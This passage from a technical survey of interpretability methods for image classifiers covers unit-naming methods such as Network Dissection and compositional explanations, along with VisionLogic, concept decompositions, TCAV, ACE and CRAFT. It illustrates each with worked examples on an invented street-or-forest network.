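To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per filter with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The filters came from a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. These percentages include only filters for which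 raters had already agreed with a human description (194 of 256 in the last layer), so they leave out the filters that are hardest to name.

Part of the gap arises because filters can only be given labels from Broden, which has too few for the simple patterns that early layers respond to. One filter that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk".

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name single filters. They replaced the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo, so the network's outputs could stay the same. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. If concepts were equally easy to find in any mixture of filters, the number should have stayed about the same. Single filters therefore match concepts better than random mixtures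 do, although a mixture chosen to fit a particular concept might match it better than any single filter.

### Names made of several concepts

A single word can be too narrow a name for a unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) examined a network in which the best one-word name for filter 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The filter responded to sports fields in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields, but not to football fields.

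Mu and Andreas kept the IoU score but allowed names to be logical formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten that score highest. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. For filter 106, a formula of three concepts raised the IoU to 0.12, and one of ten raised it to 0.17.

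They applied the search to all 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network trained on scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. This is a large relative improvement, but on average a filter's region and that of its best formula share only about a tenth of their combined area.

A longer formula can also fit a filter without revealing a single idea behind it. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 filters by hand and judged that 31 per cent were polysemantic. The other 88 filters had a meaningful combination of concepts, which took three forms:

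- In 50 filters, the words in the formula were related, such as several kinds of tower.
- In 28 filters, the words were unrelated but the images had something in common. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belonged to a filter for vertical rails, which the collection had no label for.
- In ten filters, the formula narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a search that keeps only a few candidate formulas at each step can miss the best one. It estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method also needs images with labelled regions and applies mainly to convolutional units.

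Labels are easier to obtain for text, because a program can check whether a word is present. Mu and Andreas also examined a network that takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. They searched for formulas over common words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences. Several units followed simple shortcuts. One was active when the premise contained the word "man" and the hypothesis did not, and it counted towards "contradiction". Others were active when the hypothesis contained a verb such as "sleeping".

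In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher on inputs that activated units with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31). In the text network, it tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.60), presumably because the units that a short formula could describe mostly followed shortcuts. A clear name therefore does not mean that a unit is doing something sensible, and clearly named units may be the most useful ones to find when looking for faults in a network.

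### NeSyFOLD's automatic labels

Padalkar and colleagues needed names only for the filters that appear in NeSyFOLD's rules. Their labelling algorithm uses ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which each pixel has the label of the object it belongs to. For each filter, it takes the ten images with the highest norms and masks each one with the filter's enlarged grid, so that only the part where the filter responds remains. It then gives every concept in the image a score:

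score = pixels of the concept in the masked image ÷ all pixels in the masked image

The algorithm adds up each concept's scores over the ten images and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Padalkar and colleagues call the score IoU, but its denominator leaves out the parts of the concept that the filter misses. This makes it precision, the share of the filter's region that lies on the concept.

In the example above, the precision is 0.4 for crowd and 0.5 for road, so the unit would be named "road" under NeSyFOLD's score and "crowd" under Network Dissection's. NeSyFOLD's score favours large surfaces such as roads, walls and floors, because a filter can overlap them heavily while covering only a small part of their area.

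Whether a filter misses part of its concept also matters for the rules. A rule that contains "not grass" works only if the grass filter is active whenever grass is present. Precision does not measure this, since a filter that responds to one patch of grass in a hundred, and to nothing else, has perfect precision.

A filter's label contains its highest-scoring concept and every other concept whose score is within a set margin of the highest. With scores of 0.5 for road, 0.4 for crowd and 0.1 for everything else, a margin of 0.05 gives "road1" and a margin of 0.1 gives "road1 crowd1". The numbers in these labels distinguish filters that would otherwise share a name.

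Padalkar and colleagues tested the labels on three of their three-class tasks, with margins from 0.05 to 0.2. They took test images that the rules had classified correctly, found the rule responsible for each, and looked at the masked image for each filter that the rule required to be on. If at least one concept in the label was visible, they counted the filter as adhering to its label. Average adherence rose with the margin. This way of counting guaranteed the rise, because adding a second name to a label can turn a failure into a success but can't do the reverse. The added names also make the labels less precise, since "road or crowd" is a weaker claim than "road".

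Filters retrained with Elite BackProp had higher average adherence and fewer concepts per label. This is better evidence that the labels fit, since a wider margin cannot produce both effects. But the test covers only correct classifications and active filters, so it does not check the negated conditions.

### Confirming a label on new images

In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues treat a unit's label as a hypothesis that new images can refute. They trained a network to sort ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene and examined a late layer with 64 units, 50 of which were active on at least one image.

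The Concept Induction method needs only a list of the objects in each image, not their outlines. For each unit, it collects the images that produce at least 80 per cent of the unit's maximum activation and those that produce at most 20 per cent. A logic program searches about two million Wikipedia categories for a description that fits the first group and excludes the second. The program ranks descriptions by coverage, the share of images across both groups that the description places in the correct group.

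To test a label, Dalal and colleagues used it as a search term on Google Images and ran the resulting images through the network. They considered the label confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the images found with it activated the unit. The label for unit 1 was "cross_walk". Of 186 new images found with this term, 88.7 per cent activated the unit, compared with 28.9 per cent of the images found with other labels.

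Only 20 of the 50 labels passed, even though all 50 had a coverage of at least 0.96. The label "paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images activated its unit. A label can easily get high coverage when most of the images are in the low-activation group, because a label that applies to almost nothing excludes nearly all of them. Some of the two million candidate categories will also fit by chance.

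Dalal and colleagues kept a fifth of the downloaded images to test the confirmed labels further. For 19 of the 20 units, activations were significantly higher on images for the unit's label than on the other images. The exception was the unit labelled "building", which activated on 81 per cent of the images for its label and 73 per cent of the others.

GPT-4, a language model, also proposed labels, based on the lists of objects, for what the high-activation images had in common. Labels were confirmed for 27 units this way, but only 14 of the labels were distinct. Several, such as "bathroom" and "kitchen", were the names of the network's own classes, so a rule that used them would be circular.

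#### The error margin

A unit that is active on almost every image would also pass the 80 per cent test. Unit 43, labelled "central_reservation", was active on 95.5 per cent of images of central reservations but also on 85 per cent of other images. Dalal and colleagues therefore gave each label an error margin, the percentage of images without the concept that still activate the unit. They measured it at several levels of activation, first on the downloaded images and then on 1,050 ADE20K photographs to which paid annotators had added missing labels.

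| Activation, as a share of the unit's maximum | Central reservation, downloaded (%) | Central reservation, ADE20K (%) | Crosswalk, downloaded (%) | Crosswalk, ADE20K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 85.0 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 21.5 |
| Above 20% | 58.0 | 34.3 | 6.8 | 16.4 |
| Above 40% | 19.7 | 14.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| Above 60% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

The margins from the downloaded images were only partly reliable on ADE20K. The ADE20K figure was no higher than the original margin for 28 of 33 labels at the 20 per cent level, but for only 18 at the 40 per cent level.

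Dalal and colleagues interpret a margin of 12.4 per cent for "buffet" as meaning that, when the unit is active at the chosen level, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases. That is a different quantity. The margin is a share of the images without a buffet, while the chance that a detection is wrong also depends on how common buffets are. (The margin itself did not hold for this label either, since the figure on ADE20K was 25.8 per cent.)

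The share of detections that are wrong can be much larger than the error margin. If 50 out of 1,000 photographs contain a crosswalk and 89 per cent of those 50 activate unit 1, there are about 44 correct detections. With an error margin of 28.2 per cent, that percentage of the other 950 photographs also activates the unit, which adds about 268 false detections. About 86 per cent of all detections are then wrong.

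Requiring several units to be active together reduces false detections. Unit 22 was active on 99 per cent of skyscraper images but also on 55 per cent of others. Units 22, 26, 54 and 63 were all active on 81 per cent of skyscraper images and only 13 per cent of others. A rule might therefore represent "skyscraper" better by a conjunction of the four units than by any one of them.

### Three objections to these names

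A name based on a unit's highest activations may not fit its lower ones. Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas's image experiments look only at the top 0.5 per cent of positions, and ERIC's labels come from ten images per filter. But ERIC's rules treat a filter as on whenever its norm is above the mean, which includes many images that nobody looked at when choosing the name. Unit 43, for example, is active above 60 per cent of its maximum on about 3 per cent of the images without a central reservation, but it is active at some level above zero on 45 to 85 per cent of them.

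One response is to name each part of a unit's activation range separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the IoU for activations between a lower and an upper limit, so weak and strong activations can receive different formulas. Rule extraction would need the formula that fits all activations above the rule's threshold, which would probably be longer and vaguer than the name from the top ten images.

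Synthetic images raise a different problem, because they need not resemble anything the network normally processes. Geirhos and colleagues built a network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. They took an existing feather unit and an existing doughnut unit from an image network and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. When the input is a photograph, the classifier suppresses the doughnut signal and passes the feather signal to a new unit. When the input is synthetic, it does the opposite. Noise and half-finished visualisations also look nothing like photographs, so the classifier treats them as synthetic and passes the doughnut signal throughout the visualisation process.

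Geirhos and colleagues used the same circuit to replace the visualisations of every unit in the last layer. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a second network, they added filters that are inactive on ordinary photographs but respond to the much higher activations that feature visualisation produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

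Both demonstrations require somebody to tamper with the network, which Geirhos and colleagues accept may rarely happen. They therefore also compared how unmodified networks process photographs and synthetic images, and report that the two take largely different paths through the layers. They still consider feature visualisation useful. For naming units, real photographs avoid this particular problem, since the manipulated unit in their example still responds to photographs of feathers. Synthetic images are better used to suggest a name, which researchers can then confirm with photographs.

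Even a correct name does not show that the network uses the unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Network Dissection does not test whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. In the invented network, setting the grass unit's outgoing weight to zero would leave its IoU with grass unchanged, but the unit would no longer affect any output.

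*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for text, similarly notes that Mu and Andreas did not validate the groundedness of their formulas. However, in one relevant experiment they used the weights between units and classes to choose units to target, then inserted words or image patches that the formulas picked out, and they report that the network's behaviour changed predictably. This is evidence that the network uses the targeted units, but a high IoU alone is not evidence that it uses the others.

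### From the output back to the image

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) addresses this last objection by first finding the units that account for the prediction and only then looking for the parts of the image that activate them. The method leaves the network unchanged.

#### Selecting the units

VisionLogic works with the activations that enter the network's final linear layer, which Geng and colleagues call features. It calculates each feature's contribution to the logit of the predicted class and sorts the features from the largest contribution to the smallest. Starting from the constants alone, it adds the features to the logits of all classes in this order, and stops as soon as the predicted class has the highest logit. At least one feature must be included. For class k, the logit after m features is:

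logit of k = constant of k + the sum, over the first m features, of activation × weight to k

The invented network can show what this selects. Suppose each unit counts for one class exactly as much as it counts against the other.

| Image | Output | Selected unit | Score from constant and selected unit | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | street | crowd | 2.9 | 2.75 |
| B | street | crowd | 2.3 | 0.9 |
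| C | forest | tree tops | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| D | forest | grass | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| E | forest | tree tops | −1.75 | −0.65 |
| F | street | crowd | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The selection needs only one unit for each image. In image B, the constant and the crowd unit already give street by a wide margin, so the selection omits the 1.4 that tree tops and grass subtract. A reader would learn that the crowd made this a street, but not that the trees nearly made it a forest. For image E, the explanation mentions tree tops but omits a crowd contribution of 1.2.

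The selected units are sufficient for the output but not always necessary. In image F, removing the crowd unit would lower the score from 0.65 to 0.25, but the network would still output "street". The method selects the crowd unit for this image only because it has to select at least one unit.

#### Thresholds for each class

The method then turns the selected features into predicates, with a separate threshold for each class. The threshold is the feature's lowest activation among the correctly classified training images of that class for which the method selected the feature. The method can also select a feature with a negative activation, in which case the threshold is the highest negative activation among those images. If all six invented photographs were correctly classified training images, the threshold for crowd in the street class would be 0.2, set by image F, and the threshold for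 tree tops in the forest class would be 1.4, set by image C.

Geng and colleagues applied the method to two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), all trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

| Network | Features | Median number active per image | Median number selected per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 7 | 3 |
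| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 9 | 4 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 15 | 7 |

A feature is "active" here if it passes its threshold for the predicted class. The medians were the same on the training images and the 50,000 validation images. Between 98.6 and 99.5 per cent of the features selected on validation images already had a predicate for the class, and at least 97 per cent of those passed the existing threshold.

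Many features were often active but seldom selected. For one ViT class, a feature passed its threshold in 78 per cent of the training images, but the method selected it in only 10 per cent. Naming units by activation alone would make such a feature prominent in the explanation of the class, although other features are usually enough to produce the output. The feature may still contribute in images where it is not selected, because the method stops selecting features once the predicted class is ahead.

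The short lists always match the network's output, because the method keeps adding features until they do. The predicates lack this guarantee, because they only record whether a feature passed its threshold for a class the network has already predicted and do not classify images on their own. VisionLogic therefore has no fidelity figure comparable to those of ERIC and NeSyFOLD, and its predicates cannot replace the final layer as NeSyFOLD's rules do.

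#### Blurring the image until the predicate switches off

To find out what a selected feature responds to, VisionLogic produces a Grad-CAM heatmap for the feature and draws boxes around the areas where the heatmap exceeds 60 per cent of its maximum. It then blurs the contents of the boxes and runs the network again. If the feature's activation falls below its threshold, the method accepts the boxes as the region that supports the predicate. Otherwise, it lowers the cut-off five percentage points at a time, down to 10 per cent, to include weaker areas. If no cut-off works, it repeats the search with Score-CAM, a heatmap method that masks the image in different ways and measures how the feature responds.

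Geng and colleagues tested the search on 100 validation images for each of two networks:

| Network | Heatmap | Predicates switched off | Median share of image blurred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 242 of 276 | 23.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Score-CAM | 254 of 276 | 33.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM, then Score-CAM | 274 of 276 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 95 of 129 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 109 of 129 | 57.9 |
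| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM, then Score-CAM | 116 of 129 | 46.3 |

The combined search almost always succeeded on ViT and succeeded on 90 per cent of the predicates in ResNet. Geng and colleagues repeated it with randomly placed rectangles of about the same size. On ResNet, these still switched off 105 of the 129 predicates (81 per cent), although the successful ones covered a median of 60.7 per cent of the image. On ViT, the successful random rectangles covered 27.9 per cent, only slightly more than the guided boxes.

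The heatmap therefore finds smaller regions than chance does, but switching off a predicate is a fairly easy test to pass. Blurring nearly half of a photograph removes much besides the concept. The thresholds also make the test easier for some images than others. In the invented network, the crowd activation in image F is exactly at the street threshold, so any blur that lowers it would switch the predicate off. In image A, the activation would have to fall from 1.2 to below 0.2.

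A photograph with blurred boxes is unlike the images the network was trained on, so a feature may switch off because of the blur itself. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it open. Their test also checks only whether the feature crosses its threshold, and does not require the predicted class to change.

People still have to name each feature by looking at its accepted regions in many images. One ResNet feature often marked the beaks of several kinds of bird. Another marked both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. The blur test can confirm that each region affects the feature, but not whether the feature should be called "triangle", "fox ears" or "church tops".

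### Whether the explanations help people

Geng and colleagues measured the practical value of their explanations with a test that Colin and colleagues proposed in 2022. Participants study example images with the network's outputs and explanations, then predict the network's outputs on new images without explanations. A prediction is correct if it matches the network's output, even when that output is wrong. Utility is the participants' average accuracy divided by the average accuracy of people who saw the same examples without explanations. A utility of 1.25 means that the explanations raised average accuracy by 25 per cent.

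The study recruited 531 people online, of whom 465 passed the screening. Each saw one type of explanation for one pair of animals, in three sessions with 5, 10 and 15 training images. Seven test images followed each session. The conditions included VisionLogic, no explanation, a simple heatmap, and two earlier methods that discover concepts automatically, ACE and CRAFT.

| Task | No explanation | Simple heatmap | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
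|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (detecting a bias) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver (finding an unfamiliar strategy) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox (understanding failures) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic had the highest utility of the four explanation methods in every task. In the first task, it was significantly better than every other condition, including no explanation. In the second, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not than no explanation (p = 0.16). People without explanations were already about 89 per cent accurate in that task, which left little room for improvement. In the third task, no method did better than no explanation, and the five conditions did not differ significantly.

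The clear benefit over no explanation was therefore found in only one task, with 30 people in the VisionLogic group and 25 in the comparison group. The effect was still substantial. Average accuracy rose from 68 to 85 per cent, and ACE and CRAFT did not produce this gain under the same conditions.

Participants saw boxes on the images but no names for the concepts inside them. The result supports VisionLogic's way of choosing regions, but the study did not test whether words such as "fox ears" describe the features correctly, or whether reading them would help people predict the network's behaviour.

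## Expressing influence as coefficients on concepts

A concept coefficient measures how much a concept matters to the output, which a unit's name, such as "crowd", does not show. Researchers use "influence" and "importance" for several different measures, which can support conflicting conclusions about the same unit on the same photograph.

### Four meanings of influence

The crowd unit's influence in image B could mean any of the following. The last column gives each value after doubling the unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

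| Quantity | What it measures | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Factor that multiplies the activation on every image | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Contribution | Activation × weight on one image | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sensitivity | Change in the score per step of activation, for a very small change | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of removal | Score before and after the activation becomes zero | 0.9 to −0.9 | 0.9 to −0.9 |

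Because the score is a weighted sum, the sensitivity equals the weight, and removal lowers the score by exactly the contribution. These equalities fail when the output is nonlinear, as a probability is. The network gives image A a 94 per cent probability of being a street. Near that value, small changes in activation barely change the probability, so multiplying its sensitivity to the crowd activation by that activation, 1.2, predicts a loss of 14 percentage points without the crowd. Setting the activation to zero actually lowers the probability by 35 points, to 59 per cent. Most units in a real network have further nonlinear layers between them and the output, so the same problem can affect the logits too.

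Removing a concept also requires choosing a value to replace its activation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the median activation over the dataset instead of zero, and estimates the effect as the sensitivity multiplied by the distance from that median. The median crowd activation over the six photographs is 0.4, which gives image B a score of −0.1, or forest. With the mean, 0.5, the score would be 0.1 and the output would still be street. Whether removing the crowd changes the answer for image B therefore depends on whether the researcher uses the median or the mean, and both are reasonable choices.

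### Splitting a class into concepts

The weights from the last hidden layer to a class form a list with one number per unit. For the street score, the list is (2.0, −1.5, −1.0). A concept direction is a list of the same length, and it can spread one concept over several units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, rewrite a class's weights as a sum of concept directions:

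class weights = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is a concept direction, each s is its coefficient, and r is the residual, the part of the weights that the chosen concepts do not cover. The method picks the coefficients that make the residual as short as possible.

Take two directions for the invented network, people = (1, 0, 0) and vegetation = (0, 0.8, 0.6). Both have length one and they are at right angles, so each coefficient is the dot product of the weights and the direction (multiply the matching entries and add the results). This gives 2.0 for people and −1.5 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.6 = −1.8 for vegetation. The residual is (0, −0.06, 0.08). Taking the dot product of each direction with an image's activations shows how much of the concept the image has, and the score then splits up in the same way as the weights:

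| Term | Coefficient | Amount in image B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | – | 0.5 |
| People | 2.0 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Vegetation | −1.8 | 0.76 | −1.368 |
| Residual | – | – | −0.032 |
| Total | | | 0.9 |

The total always equals the network's score, because the residual includes whatever the concepts don't account for. An explanation can therefore match the score exactly and still leave most of it unexplained.

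#### Only positive coefficients

The worked example differs from the published method in one respect. Zhou and colleagues allow only positive coefficients, reasoning that people find the negation of a concept harder to understand than the concept. They build the list greedily, at each step adding the concept that most shortens the residual while keeping every coefficient positive.

Under this restriction, the street score would keep the coefficient of 2.0 on people but lose the one on vegetation. The residual would grow from 4 to 67 per cent of the length of the weight list, and in image B it would subtract 1.4 with no concept to explain why. If the network had a separate logit for forest, the explanation of that logit could list vegetation as evidence for forest. But the explanation of the street class would still not show that tree tops lower the street score.

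#### Learning the directions and drawing the heatmaps

Zhou and colleagues took 660 objects and parts from Broden, the labelled dataset used in Network Dissection. For each one, they trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from the activations at a single position in the image, then scaled the classifier's weights to a standard length because their original scale was arbitrary. The detectors were more accurate with activations from ResNet-50 (mean average precision of 0.80, where 1 is perfect) than with activations from AlexNet (0.63).

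The directions also produce a heatmap for each concept. If the last hidden layer averages a grid of activations, a concept's contribution is also an average, and the method can plot the values at each grid position before averaging them. If the amount of vegetation in image B were 1.52 throughout the upper half and zero in the lower half, the average would be 0.76 and the heatmap would mark the upper half. For networks with several layers after the grid, Zhou and colleagues replace the class weights with the average sensitivity of the logit to each filter. This sensitivity varies between images, so each image has its own coefficients.

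In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a network classified a photograph as a topiary garden. Hedge accounts for 21 per cent of the score, palm for 8, tail for 7 and the residual for 46. In another, VGG16 correctly identified a crosswalk, but "airplane" was among the main contributions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may be right for the wrong reasons. The airplane detector could equally be responding to something else that crosswalks and airports share, since the coefficient applies to a direction and interpreting it depends on that direction being labelled correctly.

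#### What the raters judged

Zhou and colleagues showed online raters two explanations of the same output by different methods and asked which was more reasonable. They collected 200 judgements for each network and pair of methods. On average, raters preferred the decomposition to a single heatmap and to heatmaps of individual units named by Network Dissection. A second test compared explanations made by the same method for different networks that gave the same output. Raters could tell from the decomposition that ResNet-50 was more trustworthy than three weaker networks. They were less able to tell from the simplest heatmaps, and did about as well with Grad-CAM as with the decomposition.

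An explanation can seem reasonable without being faithful to the network. One rater preferred the decomposition because it "explains more items that are usually in a locker room", a reason based on what locker rooms contain rather than on how the network works. The residual, which averaged 65.9 per cent for ResNet-50 on scenes, is more informative. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside their 660 concepts. Banning negative coefficients can only lengthen the residual, so the ban may account for part of it, but they did not report how much.

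### Testing a concept the user chooses

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method for examining one concept at a time. The user collects examples of the concept, such as 30 pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in some layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

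Kim and colleagues then measure how the logit for a class would respond to a small step in that direction. For an image x with activations a, a CAV v and a logit h:

sensitivity of x = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists the logit's sensitivity to each unit. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) summarises a whole class in one number:

TCAV score = images in the class with positive sensitivity ÷ all images in the class

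In the invented network, the gradient of the score is (2.0, −1.5, −1.0) for every photograph. The sensitivity to people is therefore always 2.0, which gives a TCAV score of 1, and the sensitivity to vegetation is always −1.8, which gives a TCAV score of 0. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.01 would also get a TCAV score of 1, because only the sign of the sensitivity counts. Kim and colleagues point this out and suggest that a different measure could take size into account. At the last hidden layer of a network, TCAV can give only 0 or 1, because every image has the same gradient. Values in between appear in earlier layers, where the gradient depends on the image.

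Even a direction learned from meaningless examples produces a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer of GoogleNet.

One experiment tested TCAV on networks for which the researchers knew roughly what mattered. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network that relies on the caption should do badly on photographs without one, so accuracy on such photographs showed how much each network relied on the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture rose as the captions became less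 reliable, and the TCAV score rose with it. When 50 people tried to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can rank two very different sources of information, though it covers only a few small tasks.

TCAV helped reveal a fault in a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, and a type of lesion typical of moderate cases had a high TCAV score for the mild grade. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted wanted to reduce that lesion's importance to the network in mild cases.

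#### Scores that change between runs

The score varies from run to run because the random pictures do. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. They found the same pattern in images, text, tables and mixed data. The TCAV score may not settle in the same way, because images whose true sensitivity is zero can come out positive or negative however precise the vector becomes.

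Suppose a user tests the concept "park" on the invented network, and the concept's true direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The crowd part adds 1.2 to the sensitivity and the tree tops part subtracts 1.2, so the true sensitivity is zero. One sample of pictures might give the direction (0.61, 0.79, 0), with a sensitivity of 0.035 and a TCAV score of 1, while another might give (0.59, 0.81, 0), with a sensitivity of −0.035 and a score of 0.

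In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace this yes-or-no vote with a smooth one. The version they recommend for judging the direction of an effect divides each image's sensitivity by its standard deviation across samples of example pictures, then uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If the standard deviation for "park" were 0.07, the two samples would score 0.69 and 0.31 instead of 1 and 0. They also advise using all the pictures to fit one vector. The usual practice of splitting the pictures among several vectors and averaging the scores gave about 50 per cent more variance in their model than a smooth score with the same mean.

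The smooth score is less erratic, but it still does not measure the size of the effect and is best read as confidence in the sign. The standard deviation shrinks with more pictures, so even a sensitivity of 0.01 will eventually score close to 1. Under the same model, the score for an exactly neutral concept on a single image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many pictures are used.

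Using more pictures also cannot fix disagreement between layers. *GCAV* (2025) shows that TCAV scores in GoogleNet vary strongly from layer to layer, and that in one layer every tested concept scored high for zebra. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that a concept's vector also depends on the picture collection and on where in the image the concept appears. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that a concept's score includes the effects of correlated concepts. The method used to fit the vector seems to matter less. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the trained classifier with a difference between average activations and reports similar explanations, although it compares them only by inspection.

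### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method that generates candidate concepts automatically. ACE cuts each of about 50 images of a class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, passes it through the network and groups segments with similar activations. It then discards the segments that fit their group poorly, treats each group as a concept and gives it a TCAV score.

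Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in the Inception-V3 network. People correctly picked the odd one out of six segments 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent of the time for concepts labelled by hand. However, ACE's concepts have no names. When 30 people each chose one word for a group of segments, an average of 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym.

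To test whether the concepts mattered, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 new images in order of their scores. Without the top five, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images it had got right. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80 per cent of these collages, so loose patches of zebra skin were enough for it to answer "zebra". For the basketball class, players' jerseys scored higher than the ball. Of the 50 basketball training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

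#### Concepts from matrix factorisation

In ACE, a segment belongs to exactly one group, even if it shows a person on grass. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead let each part of an image contain several concepts in different amounts. They take random crops of images that the network assigned to a class, including the ones it got wrong, and record the activations in a table A, with a row for each crop and a column for each unit. They then look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

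A ≈ U × Wᵀ

W contains the concept directions, and U contains the amount of each concept in each crop. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so concepts can only add to each other. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and finds the concept amounts that best reproduce the image's activations. With the people and vegetation directions from above, image B contains 0.9 of people and 0.76 of vegetation. These amounts give rebuilt activations of (0.9, 0.61, 0.46) instead of (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), with a score of 0.932. The difference of 0.032 from the true score is the residual from the earlier table with its sign reversed.

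Late layers can merge several concepts into one direction, because they bring images of the same class together. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer. This can split the concept into clearer parts.

Fel and colleagues object to TCAV's use of gradients, which are noisy in large networks and become noisier further from the output. The study of vision transformers used gradients to select the features that account for an output. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations. In one transformer, the selected features reproduced an average of 74 per cent of the class score, and correcting the gradients for noise raised this to 94 per cent.

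CRAFT measures importance with total Sobol indices, which come from the study of how uncertain inputs affect a calculation. It varies all the concept amounts at random and records how much the output varies. A concept's total index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept stayed fixed. Multiplying the two amounts in image B by independent random numbers between 0 and 1 gives an index of 0.63 for people and 0.37 for vegetation. If concepts interact, the indices add up to more than 1, because each interaction counts towards every concept involved in it.

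Sobol indices cover large changes as well as small ones, but they have no sign, so vegetation could have an index of 0.37 whether it counted for street or against it. Fel and colleagues report that their importance estimates are more faithful to the network than earlier ones and that CRAFT helped people predict outputs in two of three tasks. In the later user study by Geng and colleagues, CRAFT scored lower than VisionLogic in all three tasks.

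#### Choosing a score separately

Finding concepts and scoring them are separate steps, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that ACE would work with any other importance score. Once a method has expressed the activations as amounts of concepts, the rest of the network is a function of those amounts, and any technique for scoring a function's inputs can score the concepts. In the invented network, the scores compare as follows:

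| Score | People | Vegetation | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in image B | 1.8 | −1.368 | nothing within image B |
| TCAV score | 1 | 0 | size |
| Total Sobol index in image B | 0.63 | 0.37 | direction |

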